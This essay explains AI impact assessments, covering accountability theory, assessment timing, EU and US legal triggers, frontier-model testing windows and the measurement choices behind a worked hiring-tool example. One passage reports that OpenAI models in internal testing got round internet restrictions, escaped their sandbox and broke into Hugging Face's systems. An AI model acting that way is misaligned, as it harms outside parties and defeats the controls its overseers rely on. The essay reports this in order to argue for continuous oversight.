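# Who Controls the Timing and Method of AI Impact Assessments, and How Outsiders Could Hold Developers to Account

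## What an AI impact assessment is and what accountability requires

An AI impact assessment is a documented examination of how an AI system may affect people, or has already affected them, meant to inform a decision about that system. Government agencies write them before buying software that sorts benefit claims or visa applications. Companies write them before a launch and sometimes after a scandal. A few laws require them. Article 27 of the European Union's AI Act, summarised in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), requires public bodies that use certain high-risk systems, and private firms that score people for credit or insurance, to assess the effects on fundamental rights before first use.

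A developer is an organisation that builds an AI system, and a deployer is one that uses it in its own decisions or services. Affected people are those whose lives the system changes, whether or not they use it. The developer or deployer often runs the assessment itself, and then it decides when to assess the system, what to measure and who can read the results. How much an assessment helps affected people depends heavily on who makes these choices.

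### Evaluation, audit and impact assessment

People use the terms "developer", "deployer" and "affected people" loosely, but a hiring tool shows how they differ. Suppose a software company sells a program that scores every applicant's CV from 0 to 100, and a supermarket chain interviews only applicants who score above 70. The software company is the developer, the chain is the deployer, and the affected people are the applicants, most of whom will never learn that the tool exists.

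A model evaluation measures how a model performs on a set of test cases. For a hiring model, the developer's engineers might take 10,000 old job applications that were not in its training data and count how often it rejects someone who went on to do the job well. Metcalf, Moss and colleagues, in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability* (2021), classify such error rates as measures of a system's "internal performance". An assessor needs these rates, but they don't measure what happens to the applicants.

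In an audit, an auditor checks a system or organisation against stated criteria and reports a conclusion. For the hiring tool, one criterion could be the impact ratio, one group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If the tool passes 20 of every 100 men and 14 of every 100 women, the ratio for women is 14 ÷ 20, or 0.70. US regulators have long used the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb that treats a ratio below 0.80 as a warning sign, so an auditor who applied it would flag the tool.

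*Assembling Accountability* (2021), a study by Emanuel Moss and co-authors published by the New York research institute Data & Society, distinguishes three kinds of auditor by how close they are to the developer. A first-party auditor works inside the company. A second-party auditor is an outside contractor who can see the system's internals. A third-party auditor has no tie to the company, and so is the most independent of the three, but sees only the system's outputs.

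An impact assessment is broader than an evaluation or an audit, and uses the results of both as evidence. Moss and co-authors define it as a process that documents an undertaking, evaluates the impacts it might cause and assigns responsibility for them. The assessor compares what happens with the tool to what would happen without it or with an alternative. At the supermarket chain, the assessor has to find out who would stop getting interviews, what a rejected applicant can do about a wrong score, and which of the two companies must remedy any harm.

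The wider view matters because a system can do harm even when it works as its makers intended. Data & Society calls this the specification dilemma. In its facial recognition example, a false match can lead to a wrongful arrest, but accurate matching can also frighten people away from a public assembly. Similarly, the hiring tool could pass the evaluation and the audit by predicting job performance well and selecting men and women at equal rates, yet still reject every applicant who spent three years caring for a sick parent.

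### From environmental statements to government software

Impact assessment comes from environmental law. Since 1970 the US National Environmental Policy Act has required federal agencies to study a proposed project's effects on the human environment before approving it. Data & Society describes a 2014 case in which Anadarko Petroleum wanted to drill dozens of gas wells across 1,840 acres of federal land in Wyoming. The company hired consultants, who recorded the condition of the soil, air, water and wildlife and compared the drilling plan with a smaller one and with no drilling at all. The Bureau of Land Management opened the assessment to public comment, weighed it and let the project go ahead. Anadarko chose and paid the assessors, but the Bureau had the power to refuse the permit.

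In April 2018 the AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the social effects of AI, carried the idea over to public agencies. (The legal scholar Andrew Selbst had already proposed "algorithmic impact statements" for predictive policing.) Reisman, Schultz and colleagues (2018), in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, set out five elements:

- The agency assesses its existing and proposed automated systems for effects on fairness, justice and bias.
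- It sets up a process through which outside researchers can review the systems over time.
- It tells the public what it has and what it plans to get, before it acquires anything.
- It asks for public comments and answers open questions.
- The government gives people a way to challenge an inadequate assessment or a harmful use.

The agency would repeat the process on a regular schedule, for example every two years. Reisman and colleagues wanted all of these requirements to apply however an agency acquired a system. They had in mind the New Orleans police, who had received a platform from the data-analysis company Palantir free of charge, which made it less visible to the city council than a purchase would have been. After journalists exposed the arrangement, the mayor's office let the contract lapse.

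If a city government wanted the hiring tool, it would have to describe the tool publicly before signing, hear objections, and give researchers access soon after launch (Reisman and colleagues suggest within six months). The proposal would require nothing of the supermarket chain, since it covered only public agencies. Even for the city, the scheme centres on a self-assessment, in which the organisation assesses its own system. Reisman and colleagues warned that without oversight, agencies could tick the box and forget about it, so they wanted people to be able to take complaints to an oversight body or a court.

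### The actor and the forum

Most of this work draws on accountability theory from public administration. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens, writing about the European Union, complained that the word "accountability" had come to resemble a "dustbin filled with good intentions". He deliberately defined it narrowly, as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain what it did and why. The forum can question that account and judge it, and the actor may face consequences as a result.

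A labour regulator might write to the supermarket chain, which must then explain how it uses the tool and why. The regulator's staff can ask why the cut-off is 70 and whether anyone checked what happens to carers. Finally, they can conclude that the chain acted badly and fine it or order it to stop. Accountability requires all of these stages to be possible. If the chain only posts a report on its website, it has been transparent, but Bovens does not count transparency as accountability, because no specific forum has to scrutinise what the chain has disclosed. He does not count consultation either, because applicants who comment on a draft policy may make a valuable contribution but cannot pass judgement on the chain or penalise it.

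He counts many things as consequences, including fines, dismissals, a veto over the decision and bad publicity. The forum need not impose the consequence itself, as when an ombudsman exposes waste and leaves parliament to act on it. A consequence only has to be possible, so a regulator that has never fined anyone may still be holding companies to account.

Accountability in Bovens's sense concerns past conduct, so it fits awkwardly with the many impact assessments that examine a system not yet in use. Bovens concedes that the distinction is slight in practice. Parliaments make ministers justify their position before a negotiation, and actors who expect a bad verdict change course early. Still, a chain that assesses the tool before launch has accounted only for its plan. It accounts for its conduct only if somebody compares that plan, a year later, with what happened to the applicants.

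Evaluations and records provide material for the account in this relationship. *Accountable and uncertainty-aware evaluation of sensor-based AI under distribution shift* (2026) treats its own test results as evidence that a deployer owes to a forum. The forum's questioning is easier to forget. In *Can AI be Accountable?*, Kun (2025) compared a seven-stage description of AI audits with a model of accountability similar to Bovens's. The audit stages did not explicitly include debate between the forum and the responsible party, or changes to the system afterwards. Kun therefore adds an update to the system as the last step, reasoning that the point of judging past conduct is to improve future conduct.

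### Why voluntary commitments fall short

Using Bovens's definition, Moss and co-authors at Data & Society conclude that voluntary commitments to auditing and transparency do not amount to accountability, because the actor who gives the account and the forum that judges it belong to the same circle of designers, vendors and operators. Suppose the developer's fairness team finds the ratio of 0.70 and reports it to the head of product, who weighs it against the launch date. The head of product may well decide to fix the tool, but if the launch goes ahead anyway, nobody outside can demand a reason. Moss and co-authors still expect the paperwork from such internal work to supply much of any serious assessment.

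Bovens is more lenient in accepting that an actor's obligation can be self-imposed, as in voluntary audits. A developer could therefore meet his definition by freely binding itself to an outside body with the power to question and penalise it. The weakness of such an arrangement is that the developer may also be free to leave it.

A harder objection is that the public can act as the forum. The best evidence for this is the Gender Shades project, in which Joy Buolamwini and colleagues tested commercial facial recognition products and found them least accurate on the faces of darker-skinned women. A follow-up a year later, described by Metcalf and colleagues, found that the tested products were significantly less biased than others the project had not tested, though no regulator had ordered any changes. But Data & Society points out that public attention is fickle, and that an outside auditor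 usually arrives after the harm and cannot compel a company to change. Both points seem true. Public pressure can change the companies it happens to reach, but a developer isn't accountable to the public if it is a matter of luck whether anyone questions it.

An outside forum can fail too. It may lack the power to order a change. Or the law may require companies to demonstrate compliance and then let them decide what compliance consists of, a pattern that the scholars Lauren Edelman and Shauhin Talesh call legal endogeneity. Critics have made a related complaint about Canada's scored questionnaire for government agencies. For this reason Moss and co-authors look at the whole regime around an assessment. From five older kinds (fiscal, environmental, human rights, data protection and privacy assessments) they draw ten components that any regime has to settle in some way:

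1. Sources of legitimacy: the law or accepted norm that gives the assessment its authority.
2. Actors and forum: who must answer, and to whom.
3. Catalyzing event: the trigger that makes an assessment due.
4. Time frame: whether the work happens before deployment, after it, or repeatedly.
5. Public access: who can read the assessment and the evidence behind it.
6. Public consultation: whose views the assessors must seek.
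7. Method: the techniques for foreseeing or measuring effects.
8. Assessors: who does the work, and how independent they are.
9. Impacts: the measurable effects that stand in for harm.
10. Harms and redress: what people suffer, and how they obtain a remedy.

They recommend no single arrangement of the ten. None of the AI schemes that they examined in 2021 dealt adequately with them all.

### How impacts and accountability define each other

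Impacts and harms are separate items on that list because an impact is a proxy for harm that an institution can measure and act on. Data & Society gives the example of a hiring algorithm, where unequal error rates for men and women are an impact and unfair exclusion from a job is the harm.

Metcalf and colleagues go further, arguing that a harm becomes an impact only within a relationship that obliges somebody to identify it and to justify or repair it. Before anyone can measure an effect, somebody has to attribute it to the system and decide which organisation must answer for it. That organisation then measures the effects it expects to answer for, and a forum can hold it accountable only for effects that both sides have agreed how to describe. Impacts and accountability therefore shape each other, and a harm that nobody answers for may never be counted.

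Their evidence from the technical literature is suggestive. Research on algorithmic fairness in the United States has concentrated on disparities between groups protected by Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, such as those defined by race or sex. They attribute this partly to companies wanting to limit their liability. At the supermarket chain, the same focus would produce a ratio for women but none for carers. If no law, regulator or union holds the chain accountable for how it treats carers, its assessor has no data from which to calculate one.

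In 2018, under international pressure over its part in the violence in Myanmar, Facebook hired the consultancy Business for Social Responsibility to assess its effects on human rights. The consultants interviewed about 60 people there and reported impacts on rights such as security, privacy and freedom of expression. Some 650,000 Rohingya had fled to Bangladesh, yet the word "refugee" does not appear in the assessment. No forum had the power to send it back for revision. Facebook did publish the assessment and remove accounts linked to the Myanmar military. Metcalf and colleagues attribute the removals to both the assessment and public pressure.

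They also describe a circular problem they call the assessor's regress. To know whether an assessment has caught the relevant harms, people must already know which harms the system could cause, but they need an assessment to find that out. More measurement narrows the gap but never closes it. In their view, only a legitimate forum can close it, once regulators, companies, independent investigators and affected communities agree that the list of harms is good enough.

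Taken literally, the claim is too strong, because Gender Shades counted errors that no company then had to answer for. Metcalf and colleagues could reply that those errors were not yet "impacts" in their sense, but that would make the claim partly true by definition. A more defensible version is that outsiders can discover a harm without anyone's permission, but an organisation that assesses itself has little reason to look for one that nobody will ask about. Reisman and colleagues describe a highway in Corpus Christi, Texas, whose environmental assessment failed to anticipate that the road would further segregate a historically Black neighbourhood. The residents had somewhere to take their complaint, and they obtained a settlement worth millions of dollars.

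### Six decisions

Whoever runs an assessment has to decide when it happens, how to do it, who carries it out, what that person can see, who reads the result, and what follows from it. In existing practice, the organisation under assessment makes many of these decisions. Data & Society found that companies' own staff usually carry out data protection assessments, and that companies can choose whether to publish these and their human rights assessments. A company that commissions a human rights assessment also decides which impacts to address. US federal agencies, by contrast, must publish their privacy assessments.

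| Decision | Who normally makes it in a self-assessment | What this could mean for the hiring tool |
|---|---|---|
| When | The developer or deployer, unless a law sets the trigger | The chain starts work after it has signed the contract |
| How | The same organisation's legal, technical or policy staff | They compare men with women and leave out carers |
| By whom | The organisation's managers | They pick the recruitment department, which chose the tool |
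| With what access | The organisation, and the developer if the deployer only bought the system | The developer withholds the model as a trade secret |
| Published to whom | The organisation, unless a law requires publication | Rejected applicants never hear of the report |
| With what consequence | The organisation's managers | They launch the tool unchanged |

A law can settle some of these decisions and leave the others where they were. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* says that Article 27 of the AI Act requires an assessment before first use and lists what it must contain, including the people affected, the specific risks and the arrangements if those risks materialise. The deployer still carries out the assessment. The article could cover a city council that used the tool to hire staff, but it would not cover the supermarket chain, which is a private employer.

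## When an assessment takes place and whether it can still change the decision

An assessment can influence a system only while someone can still change it. At the start of a project, the developer can change the system easily but has little evidence about what it will do. By the time good evidence is available, the developer has trained the model, customers have signed contracts and staff have built their work around the tool, so changes are harder to make. Scholars of technology call this the Collingridge dilemma. Whoever sets an assessment's date therefore has considerable influence over the outcome, even if someone else does the assessment.

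### From design to later changes

At the design stage, the developer of the hiring tool decides what the score should predict, such as a manager's rating after the first year, and which parts of a CV should count. Nobody can calculate an impact ratio yet because there is no model, but an assessor can ask recruiters how they interpret employment gaps and ask carers how often they have them. At this point, the developer can remove gaps from the inputs by changing one line of the specification.

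After training, the developer can run the model on old applications and compare the results across groups. The assessor then has figures for past applicants, but can't tell from them how a busy recruiter will treat a score of 69. Retraining a small hiring model may take days, but a new training run is a far bigger decision for a frontier developer, a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models. It can more cheaply train the finished model a little further or put restrictions around it.

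Before relying on the tool, the supermarket chain might try it internally, scoring applicants in one region for two months while recruiters decide without seeing the scores. The trial would show who would have lost an interview before anyone does, and the chain could still decide not to use the tool. Internal use at a frontier developer is less like a trial because employees may give the new model real work on the company's own code and computers, where it can do damage before any customer uses it.

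Once the tool is live, the chain can count real interviews and hear complaints. It can still lower the cut-off from 70 to 60 in an afternoon. Dropping the tool is harder if the chain has signed a three-year contract and laid off its CV screeners, and no later fix gives applicants rejected last month the interviews they missed. Letting the public download a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) is even harder to undo, because the developer cannot recall them.

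Later, the developer updates the tool, the chain starts using it for managers as well as shop staff, or applicants start writing their CVs with chatbots. A year of hires gives the assessor the best evidence so far, but it covers only the people the chain hired, because the chain never learns how those it rejected would have done.

Data & Society says a record of harms could help developers redesign their products, vendors buy less harmful ones, and regulators weigh a product's benefits against its harms. A late assessment may still be useful to a regulator or the next buyer, but it is much less likely to lead to a redesign.

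### Assessments that come too early, too late or only once

An assessment comes too early if the system keeps changing after the assessor has finished. Suppose the developer assesses a prototype that ranks warehouse applicants, then adds video interviews and sells the product for office jobs. Its report accurately describes the prototype, but not the product it sells. Outside testers of frontier models face a similar problem. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes how these testers have typically worked with checkpoints, which are snapshots of a model, some from before release. If the developer trains the model further, the results may not apply to the version that customers get.

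An assessment comes too late if its findings reach people who have already committed themselves. Requiring an assessment before first use does not prevent this. The chain might sign the contract in March, assess the tool in May and launch it in June. It would meet the requirement, but it would already have chosen between this tool, a rival and no tool when it signed, and by May the assessor could influence little more than the cut-off and the training manual.

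Even a well-timed assessment can go out of date if it is done only once. If the impact ratio for women is 0.85 at launch and an update lowers it to 0.72 the following spring, the launch report still describes the launch version correctly, but nobody is required to calculate the new ratio. Repeating the assessment in private creates another problem, because a company that tests many times can choose which result to report.

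### Can an early assessor foresee the harm?

In *An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (2021), Selbst argues that assessments should start early. He thinks an assessment should make developers think methodically about a system's effects before they put it into use, while risks are still easy to correct, and should leave a record of what they decided and why. He draws partly on the "values in design" tradition, whose proponents hold that a finished product is more likely to reflect social values if its designers consider them early.

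He argues that assessments will improve systems only in organisations that feel a social obligation, and that firms which merely want to comply will gain little. He thinks the record is worth having either way, because the public and policymakers know so little about how developers make their choices. Although he doesn't make this point, his argument also bears on timing, because an engineer who writes down the reason for a choice in the week she makes it leaves better evidence than one who reconstructs it two years later with a lawyer present.

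Christian Sandvig, who studies algorithms at the University of Michigan, was more doubtful when he testified to a Canadian parliamentary committee. According to the transcript on openparliament.ca, he divided the harms of AI into those people could foresee and those they could not, and said he was afraid the unforeseeable group was "quite large". He said many scandals over computer systems seem to involve results that no one would have wanted. He granted that an assessment might have made the developer think harder and build something different, but said it is hard to imagine anyone foreseeing some of the results.

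Selbst accepts much of the premise. He writes that nobody can yet predict in detail whether a given AI system will be more or less biased than the people it replaces, and he treats hard-to-measure effects as a reason to require assessments. The disagreement is about how much of the uncertainty an early inquiry could remove. Sandvig offered little evidence on this point, since he raised a worry but didn't count cases. An unintended result may still have been predictable. The developer of the hiring tool might never have intended to exclude carers, but an afternoon with a carers' charity would probably have raised the problem. It would be much harder to predict that applicants will learn which phrases raise their scores, and that coaching companies will sell those phrases to people who can afford them.

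Repeat assessment partly answers Sandvig because the assessor can look at what has happened since the last assessment, and so depends less on prediction. Suppose an update causes the tool to wrongly reject 200 carers a month, starting on a random date. If checks reliably catch the problem, it lasts six months on average and affects 1,200 people with yearly checks, compared with six weeks and 300 people with quarterly ones. The expected number of people affected is the number wrongly rejected each month multiplied by half the interval between checks, in months.

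The calculation holds only if someone is looking for the harm. An assessor who compares only men and women each quarter will miss the carers however often the assessment is repeated, so repeat assessments also need to draw on complaints and open-ended questions. Repeating an assessment can shorten a continuing harm, but it doesn't help with one that is sudden and large, which is the kind that worries people most about frontier models. For those harms, early assessment matters more and Sandvig's objection is stronger.

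### What triggers an assessment in law

Three of the best-known legal triggers attach to quite different moments.

| Law | When the assessment is due | When it must happen again | Who else has a say before the project starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| US National Environmental Policy Act | Before a federal agency irreversibly commits itself | When the project or the evidence changes significantly | The agency decides, and a court can order a new assessment |
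| GDPR, Article 35 | Before processing that is likely to put people at high risk | At least when the risk changes, where a review is necessary | The data protection authority, if high risk remains |
| EU AI Act, Article 27 | Before the first use of certain high-risk systems | When the deployer considers the information out of date | Nobody has to approve it |

The US environmental law reaches many private companies because, as Selbst explains, it applies to any project that needs federal money or a federal permit. The Act requires the agency's statement to accompany a proposal through review and to cover any "irreversible and irretrievable commitments" of resources. Federal courts have inferred from this that the agency must do the assessment before it makes such a commitment. In 2000 an appeals court applied this rule to the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, which had signed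 an agreement to support the Makah tribe's plan to hunt grey whales before assessing the plan's effects. No hunt had taken place by the time of the assessment, but the judges still held that it came too late and ordered a new one.

The same approach would catch the chain that signed in March and assessed in May, if the law covered that chain. But the environmental rule still allows an agency to choose a harmful option after a proper assessment. In 2025 the White House Council on Environmental Quality also withdrew its detailed government-wide regulations for the process, so the timing now depends on the statute, the courts and each agency's own procedures.

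In the EU, the older duty comes from data protection law. Under Article 35 of *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an organisation that plans to use personal data in a way likely to put people's rights at high risk must assess the effects "prior to the processing". The cases that always count include extensive automated evaluation of people that leads to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. A supermarket chain that interviews only applicants who score above 70 would very likely be covered, so a private employer that Article 27 of the AI Act leaves out still has to do some kind of assessment.

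"Processing" is also a broad word. It covers the developer's use of 10,000 old applications to test its model as well as the scoring of new applicants, so the duty can arise long before the tool is sold. But a company could technically comply by filling in the form the night before processing starts. European data protection authorities tried to prevent this in guidelines. PANELFIT's *At what point in time does the DPIA need to be carried out/updated?*, from an EU-funded research project, quotes their advice that the work should start "as early as is practicable". *Article 29 Working Party adopts guidelines on Data Protection Impact Assessments*, by the law firm RPC, reports that they also want organisations to treat the assessment as a continual process rather than a one-time exercise.

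Article 36 of the GDPR gives the assessment some influence over the decision itself. If the assessment shows a high risk that the organisation has not managed to reduce, the organisation must consult the data protection authority before going ahead. If the authority thinks the plan would break the law, it has eight weeks to give written advice, or 14 weeks for a complicated case, and it can pause the deadline while it waits for information. It can also use its ordinary powers, which include banning the processing. But the organisation itself judges whether its safeguards have reduced the risk enough, and if it decides they have, it does not have to consult the authority. For work in the public interest, such as social protection, a member state can close this gap by requiring the authority's permission in advance.

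These rules may change. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced on 21 October that member governments had agreed their position on simplifying data protection law, but that position is not yet law.

Article 27 of the AI Act has a similar starting point but less force. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 27*, it binds public bodies, private firms that provide public services, credit scorers and insurers. The deployer must describe how long and how often it intends to use the system, which at least lets a later reader compare the plan with what happened. The deployer must also update the information if it considers that any part of the assessment has changed or gone out of date. Because this duty depends on the deployer's own judgment, a city council that never looks at its hiring data would have no reason to consider anything out of date.

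A deployer may also rely on an earlier assessment of a similar case, or on one by the system's provider. This saves small councils from repeating each other's work, but it also lets a council adopt an assessment written for another version of the tool and another group of applicants. Once the assessment is finished, the deployer notifies the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act, and sends it the completed questionnaire. Article 27 has no waiting period like the one in Article 36 of the GDPR, so the council can switch the tool on as soon as it has notified the authority.

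### When Article 27 now applies

The AI Act came into force in August 2024, and its rules for most high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. EUR-Lex's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), an amending law adopted in July 2026, moved the date for the systems relevant to Article 27 to 2 December 2027. As of December 2026, the obligation to carry out a fundamental rights assessment is still a year away.

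Lawmakers gave late technical standards as one of the main reasons, along with delays in setting up national authorities. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that the European Commission asked the standards bodies in May 2023 to deliver by April 2025. They missed that deadline and a later one in August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one standard, on how AI providers manage quality. The late standards are only partly relevant to Article 27, because they mostly tell providers how to build and document a compliant system, whereas Article 27 requires deployers, such as a council or a bank, to consider the people they will use the system on. Deployers need some information from the provider to do that, but they could have started on the rest.

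Older systems get more time to comply, and some may never have to. If a system reaches the market or enters service before 2 December 2027, the Act's high-risk rules apply only if its design changes significantly after that date. Providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must nevertheless comply by 2 August 2030. A city that starts using the hiring tool in November 2027 could therefore wait more than two and a half years to assess its effects on fundamental rights, while a city that introduces a new tool two months later must assess them before using it. A bank with an older credit-scoring system has no final deadline. It could change its cut-off or start scoring a new group of customers, and under the law's wording neither would obviously count as a change in the system's *design*.

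This gives vendors and their customers a reason to put systems into service before the deadline, although the GDPR already requires an assessment for many of these systems.

The amendments also loosen the link between the two assessments. The original Article 27 said a fundamental rights assessment should "complement" an existing data protection assessment. The new wording, in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), lets deployers copy in the relevant parts or refer to them. This is sensible where the facts are the same, but the data protection assessment may be several years older, and the new paragraph does not expressly require anyone to check whether the copied parts are still true.

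### Testing time and late safety reports

None of these triggers was written mainly for frontier models, and for years frontier developers mostly set their own timetables. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time it gave staff and outside groups for safety tests from months to days. Testers had about six months with GPT-4 before its launch in 2023, but some had less than a week with o3, a later model, before its release. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made its evaluations faster.

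Both accounts can be true. Automation speeds up existing tests, but it helps much less when a tester is still exploring to work out what to test for. The newspaper relied largely on unnamed people, and its account does not show that the shorter tests missed anything in o3. But the GPT-4 tester's recollection suggests why a week might be too short. If a serious problem takes two months of exploration to find, testers will not find it until after release.

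The complaint about Google in the same spring was about late publication. Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to users in March 2025 but published its safety documentation only weeks later, as TechCrunch reported. The company said that the early version was experimental and that it had already tested the model. It may well have done so, since a late report doesn't prove late testing. But nobody outside the company could check the tests, or object to them, before people were using the model. And if the duty to publish begins only when a company declares a model generally available, the company can decide when that duty begins by choosing what to call the release.

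By autumn 2026, practice had become somewhat more formal, but developers kept much of their discretion. In the safety frameworks that Charnock and colleagues quote, Anthropic and Google DeepMind undertake to use external evaluations "as appropriate", and OpenAI says it will work with third parties "when available and feasible". Neither phrase gives outside testers a minimum number of days. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models goes further by requiring signatories to ensure that qualified independent evaluators test their models. A 2026 Illinois law, SB 315, requires large frontier developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with it, whether or not they release a model. An annual date is harder to move than a launch, but a developer can release and retire several models between audits.

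Developers can fairly object that every week of testing delays a product while competitors ship theirs, and that a fixed minimum testing period would treat a small update like a new generation of models. These objections support scaling the testing time to the size of the change. They give less support to letting a company decide the time under deadline, when it has the most to lose by waiting. Some proposals would therefore set a waiting period between one model and the next.

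### Why a release trigger misses internal use

More testing time before release would still leave a gap, because frontier developers use their models internally before releasing them. According to Charnock and colleagues, developers increasingly give their most capable models safety-critical tasks and use them to automate parts of AI research. Most outside evaluators have tested models through an external interface, so they could learn little about the company's monitoring or what its own AI agents are allowed to do.

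An incident in 2026 shows that AI models can cause harm before release. During internal testing, OpenAI models got round restrictions on their internet access, escaped the sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment) and broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face was not a customer testing the models, and a rule requiring assessment at release would not yet have applied. Two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, investigated in July and August, after the damage was done. Even a perfectly run pre-release assessment could have come too late, because the harm occurred while the developer was still testing.

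Charnock and colleagues therefore recommend continuous assessment by evaluators inside the company, with targeted investigations after a serious incident or a material change. They also consider visits that are periodic, unannounced or at the developer's discretion. Where continuous assessment isn't yet feasible, they would accept periodic reviews with follow-up after particular events, but only in the interim. The evidence behind the proposal comes from only two short engagements. One of them, a three-week trial at Anthropic in March 2026, found several vulnerabilities unknown to the company, which suggests that evaluators can find problems before an incident prompts an investigation.

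Continuous assessment takes time on both sides and may slow or displace other work, as Charnock and colleagues acknowledge. It also still needs triggers, because somebody has to decide which changes are "material", and a developer could reasonably say that a slightly better model doesn't count. A more workable trigger might be when staff first let a model act on the company's own systems, or give it access to something it could not reach before. The developer's computers normally record both events, so an outsider with access to those records could establish the date without relying on the company's opinion of how important the change was.

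## Who sets the scope, measures and standards

A law can set the date of an assessment and still let the developer decide what the assessor counts. Somebody has to choose where the system begins and ends, which groups and harms to include, which data to use, what to measure, what to compare the result with, and how bad a result must be to cause concern. Two competent assessors who make these choices differently can reach opposite conclusions about the same hiring tool, even if both calculate correctly.

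### The choices that make up a method

People can disagree even about what counts as part of the hiring tool. An assessor could examine only the model that produces the scores, or the model and the supermarket chain's cut-off of 70, or everything between the job advert and the interview. Suppose men's scores average 60 and women's 57, both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10. A developer that looks only at the model sees a three-point gap, which seems small. With a cut-off of 50, about 84% of men and 76% of women would get an interview, so the women's rate would be 0.90 times the men's. With the chain's cut-off of 70, only about 16% of men and 10% of women get one, and the ratio drops to 0.61. An assessor who leaves out the cut-off won't find that disparity.

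EU law gives the developer a large say in the scope of its risk analysis. The AI Act ties much of that analysis to the system's "intended purpose", which means the use that the provider (roughly, the Act's word for the developer) describes in its instructions, sales material and technical documents. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), a draft European standard, adopts the same definition. A developer that writes "for warehouse jobs" can therefore leave office jobs out of its main analysis. This freedom is limited, because the developer's advertising also counts and the draft covers reasonably foreseeable misuse.

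The obvious groups to compare are those that discrimination law protects, which often do not include carers. Equinet's *How to use the AIA to investigate AI bias and discrimination* (2025), a guide for Europe's national equality bodies, lists discrimination against new, unprotected groups as an open challenge, along with gaps in the data needed to measure bias. The chain could fill one such gap by asking about caring on its application form, but it would then collect sensitive information from every applicant.

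Choosing the harms is harder still, because what an assessor can measure may be only indirectly connected to what people suffer. Metcalf and colleagues point out that environmental assessors measure pollutants in water, although the harm is illness. Connecting the two requires a chemist who knows how a toxin moves through groundwater, a clinician who knows its effects on the body and a psychologist who knows how exposure affects children's learning. Similarly, an engineer with a table of scores can say how many women the tool rejected, but she would need other people's knowledge, including the applicants' own, to say how six months of unexplained rejections affected them.

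The choice of measure can make the same disparity look mild or alarming. Suppose a benefits agency's fraud software clears 99% of claimants in one group and 95% in another. The ratio of the two clearance rates is 0.96, which looks harmless. But the software flags 1% of the first group and 5% of the second, so people in the second group are five times as likely to face an investigation. A vendor would prefer to publish the ratio of clearance rates.

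An assessor also needs a comparison case, and often has to imagine it. For this reason, Metcalf and colleagues call impact assessment as much a thought experiment as an empirical exercise. If the chain's recruiters used to select women at 0.65 times the rate of men, a tool with a ratio of 0.70 is a slight improvement, but it compares poorly with a rival tool that achieves 0.90. If the chain never measured its recruiters' decisions, the recruiters' ratio is a guess, though it may still appear in the report as a baseline.

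Finally, somebody has to set the threshold for concern. People easily assume that anything within the threshold is safe, and they can be badly wrong. Metcalf and colleagues give the example of lead. Environmental risk assessments helped set permitted exposure levels, and researchers later found that levels once permitted had affected children's thinking and behaviour. Thresholds for AI systems are less settled, and Equinet names their ambiguity as another open challenge.

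### How pooling hides two disparities

The impact ratio is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most selected group. It shows how much depends on these choices even when the formula is fixed. Under the four-fifths rule, a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign.

Suppose two employers use the same hiring tool on applicants from groups A and B.

| | Group A selected | Group B selected | Less selected group | Impact ratio |
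|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employer 1 | 100 of 200 (50%) | 35 of 100 (35%) | B | 0.70 |
| Employer 2 | 40 of 200 (20%) | 120 of 400 (30%) | A | 0.67 |
| Both together | 140 of 400 (35%) | 155 of 500 (31%) | B | 0.89 |

Each employer's figure is below 0.8, but the pooled figure is comfortably above it because the two disparities run in opposite directions and largely cancel out. To reach 0.8, employer 1 would have had to select five more people from group B, and employer 2 eight more from group A. Someone from group B whom employer 1 turned down gains nothing from employer 2's preference for group B.

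Pooling two employers' data can also produce a disparity that neither employer has. Suppose one employer selects half of its applicants and the other selects a tenth, and each treats groups A and B identically. If 180 people from A and 20 from B apply to the first, and 20 from A and 180 from B apply to the second, the pooled selection rates are 46% for A and 14% for B, a ratio of 0.30. This disparity might be important evidence of who applies where, but it would be unfair to blame either employer's selection decisions for it.

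Pooling data from several employers can be legitimate, because it gives steadier figures. If a small employer selects five of ten applicants from A and two of five from B, its ratio is 0.80, but selecting one fewer person from B would have lowered it to 0.40. A sensible report would therefore give the pooled ratio, the ratio for each employer and the number of people each ratio is based on. But often only the developer holds data from all its customers, so it can decide which of these figures others see.

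An outside assessor doesn't necessarily solve the problem, because a law or contract may already have decided what the assessor will examine. New York City, for example, requires hiring tools to be audited using impact ratios. In *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US advocacy group, judges that the law's scope appears too narrow to have changed employers' behaviour much.

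### Developer discretion and legal endogeneity

Developers have a reasonable case for choosing their own methods. They know their systems best, and Metcalf and colleagues accept that the organisation under assessment must supply some of the expertise, starting with a technical description. A method that suits one system may be useless for another. For example, selection rates are a sensible measure for a hiring tool but don't apply to a chatbot that answers medical questions. Developers that can choose their own tests can also run them during the design stage, without waiting for anyone to approve the method.

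Researchers haven't agreed on a best method that a regulator could impose. Skoric, Ghebreab and Sileno argue in *Roles of Standardised Criteria in Assessing Societal Impact of AI* that no single assessment fits every context, and that there is no consensus on what a high-quality one looks like. They cite a 2023 review of 38 methods that found significant differences between them. Some focused on data and others on consulting people, and some emphasised publication while others served internal compliance. Metcalf and colleagues warn that a prescribed process may itself miss harms. A rule that asks for ratios by sex and race, for example, could lead a busy assessor to calculate those two and check nothing else.

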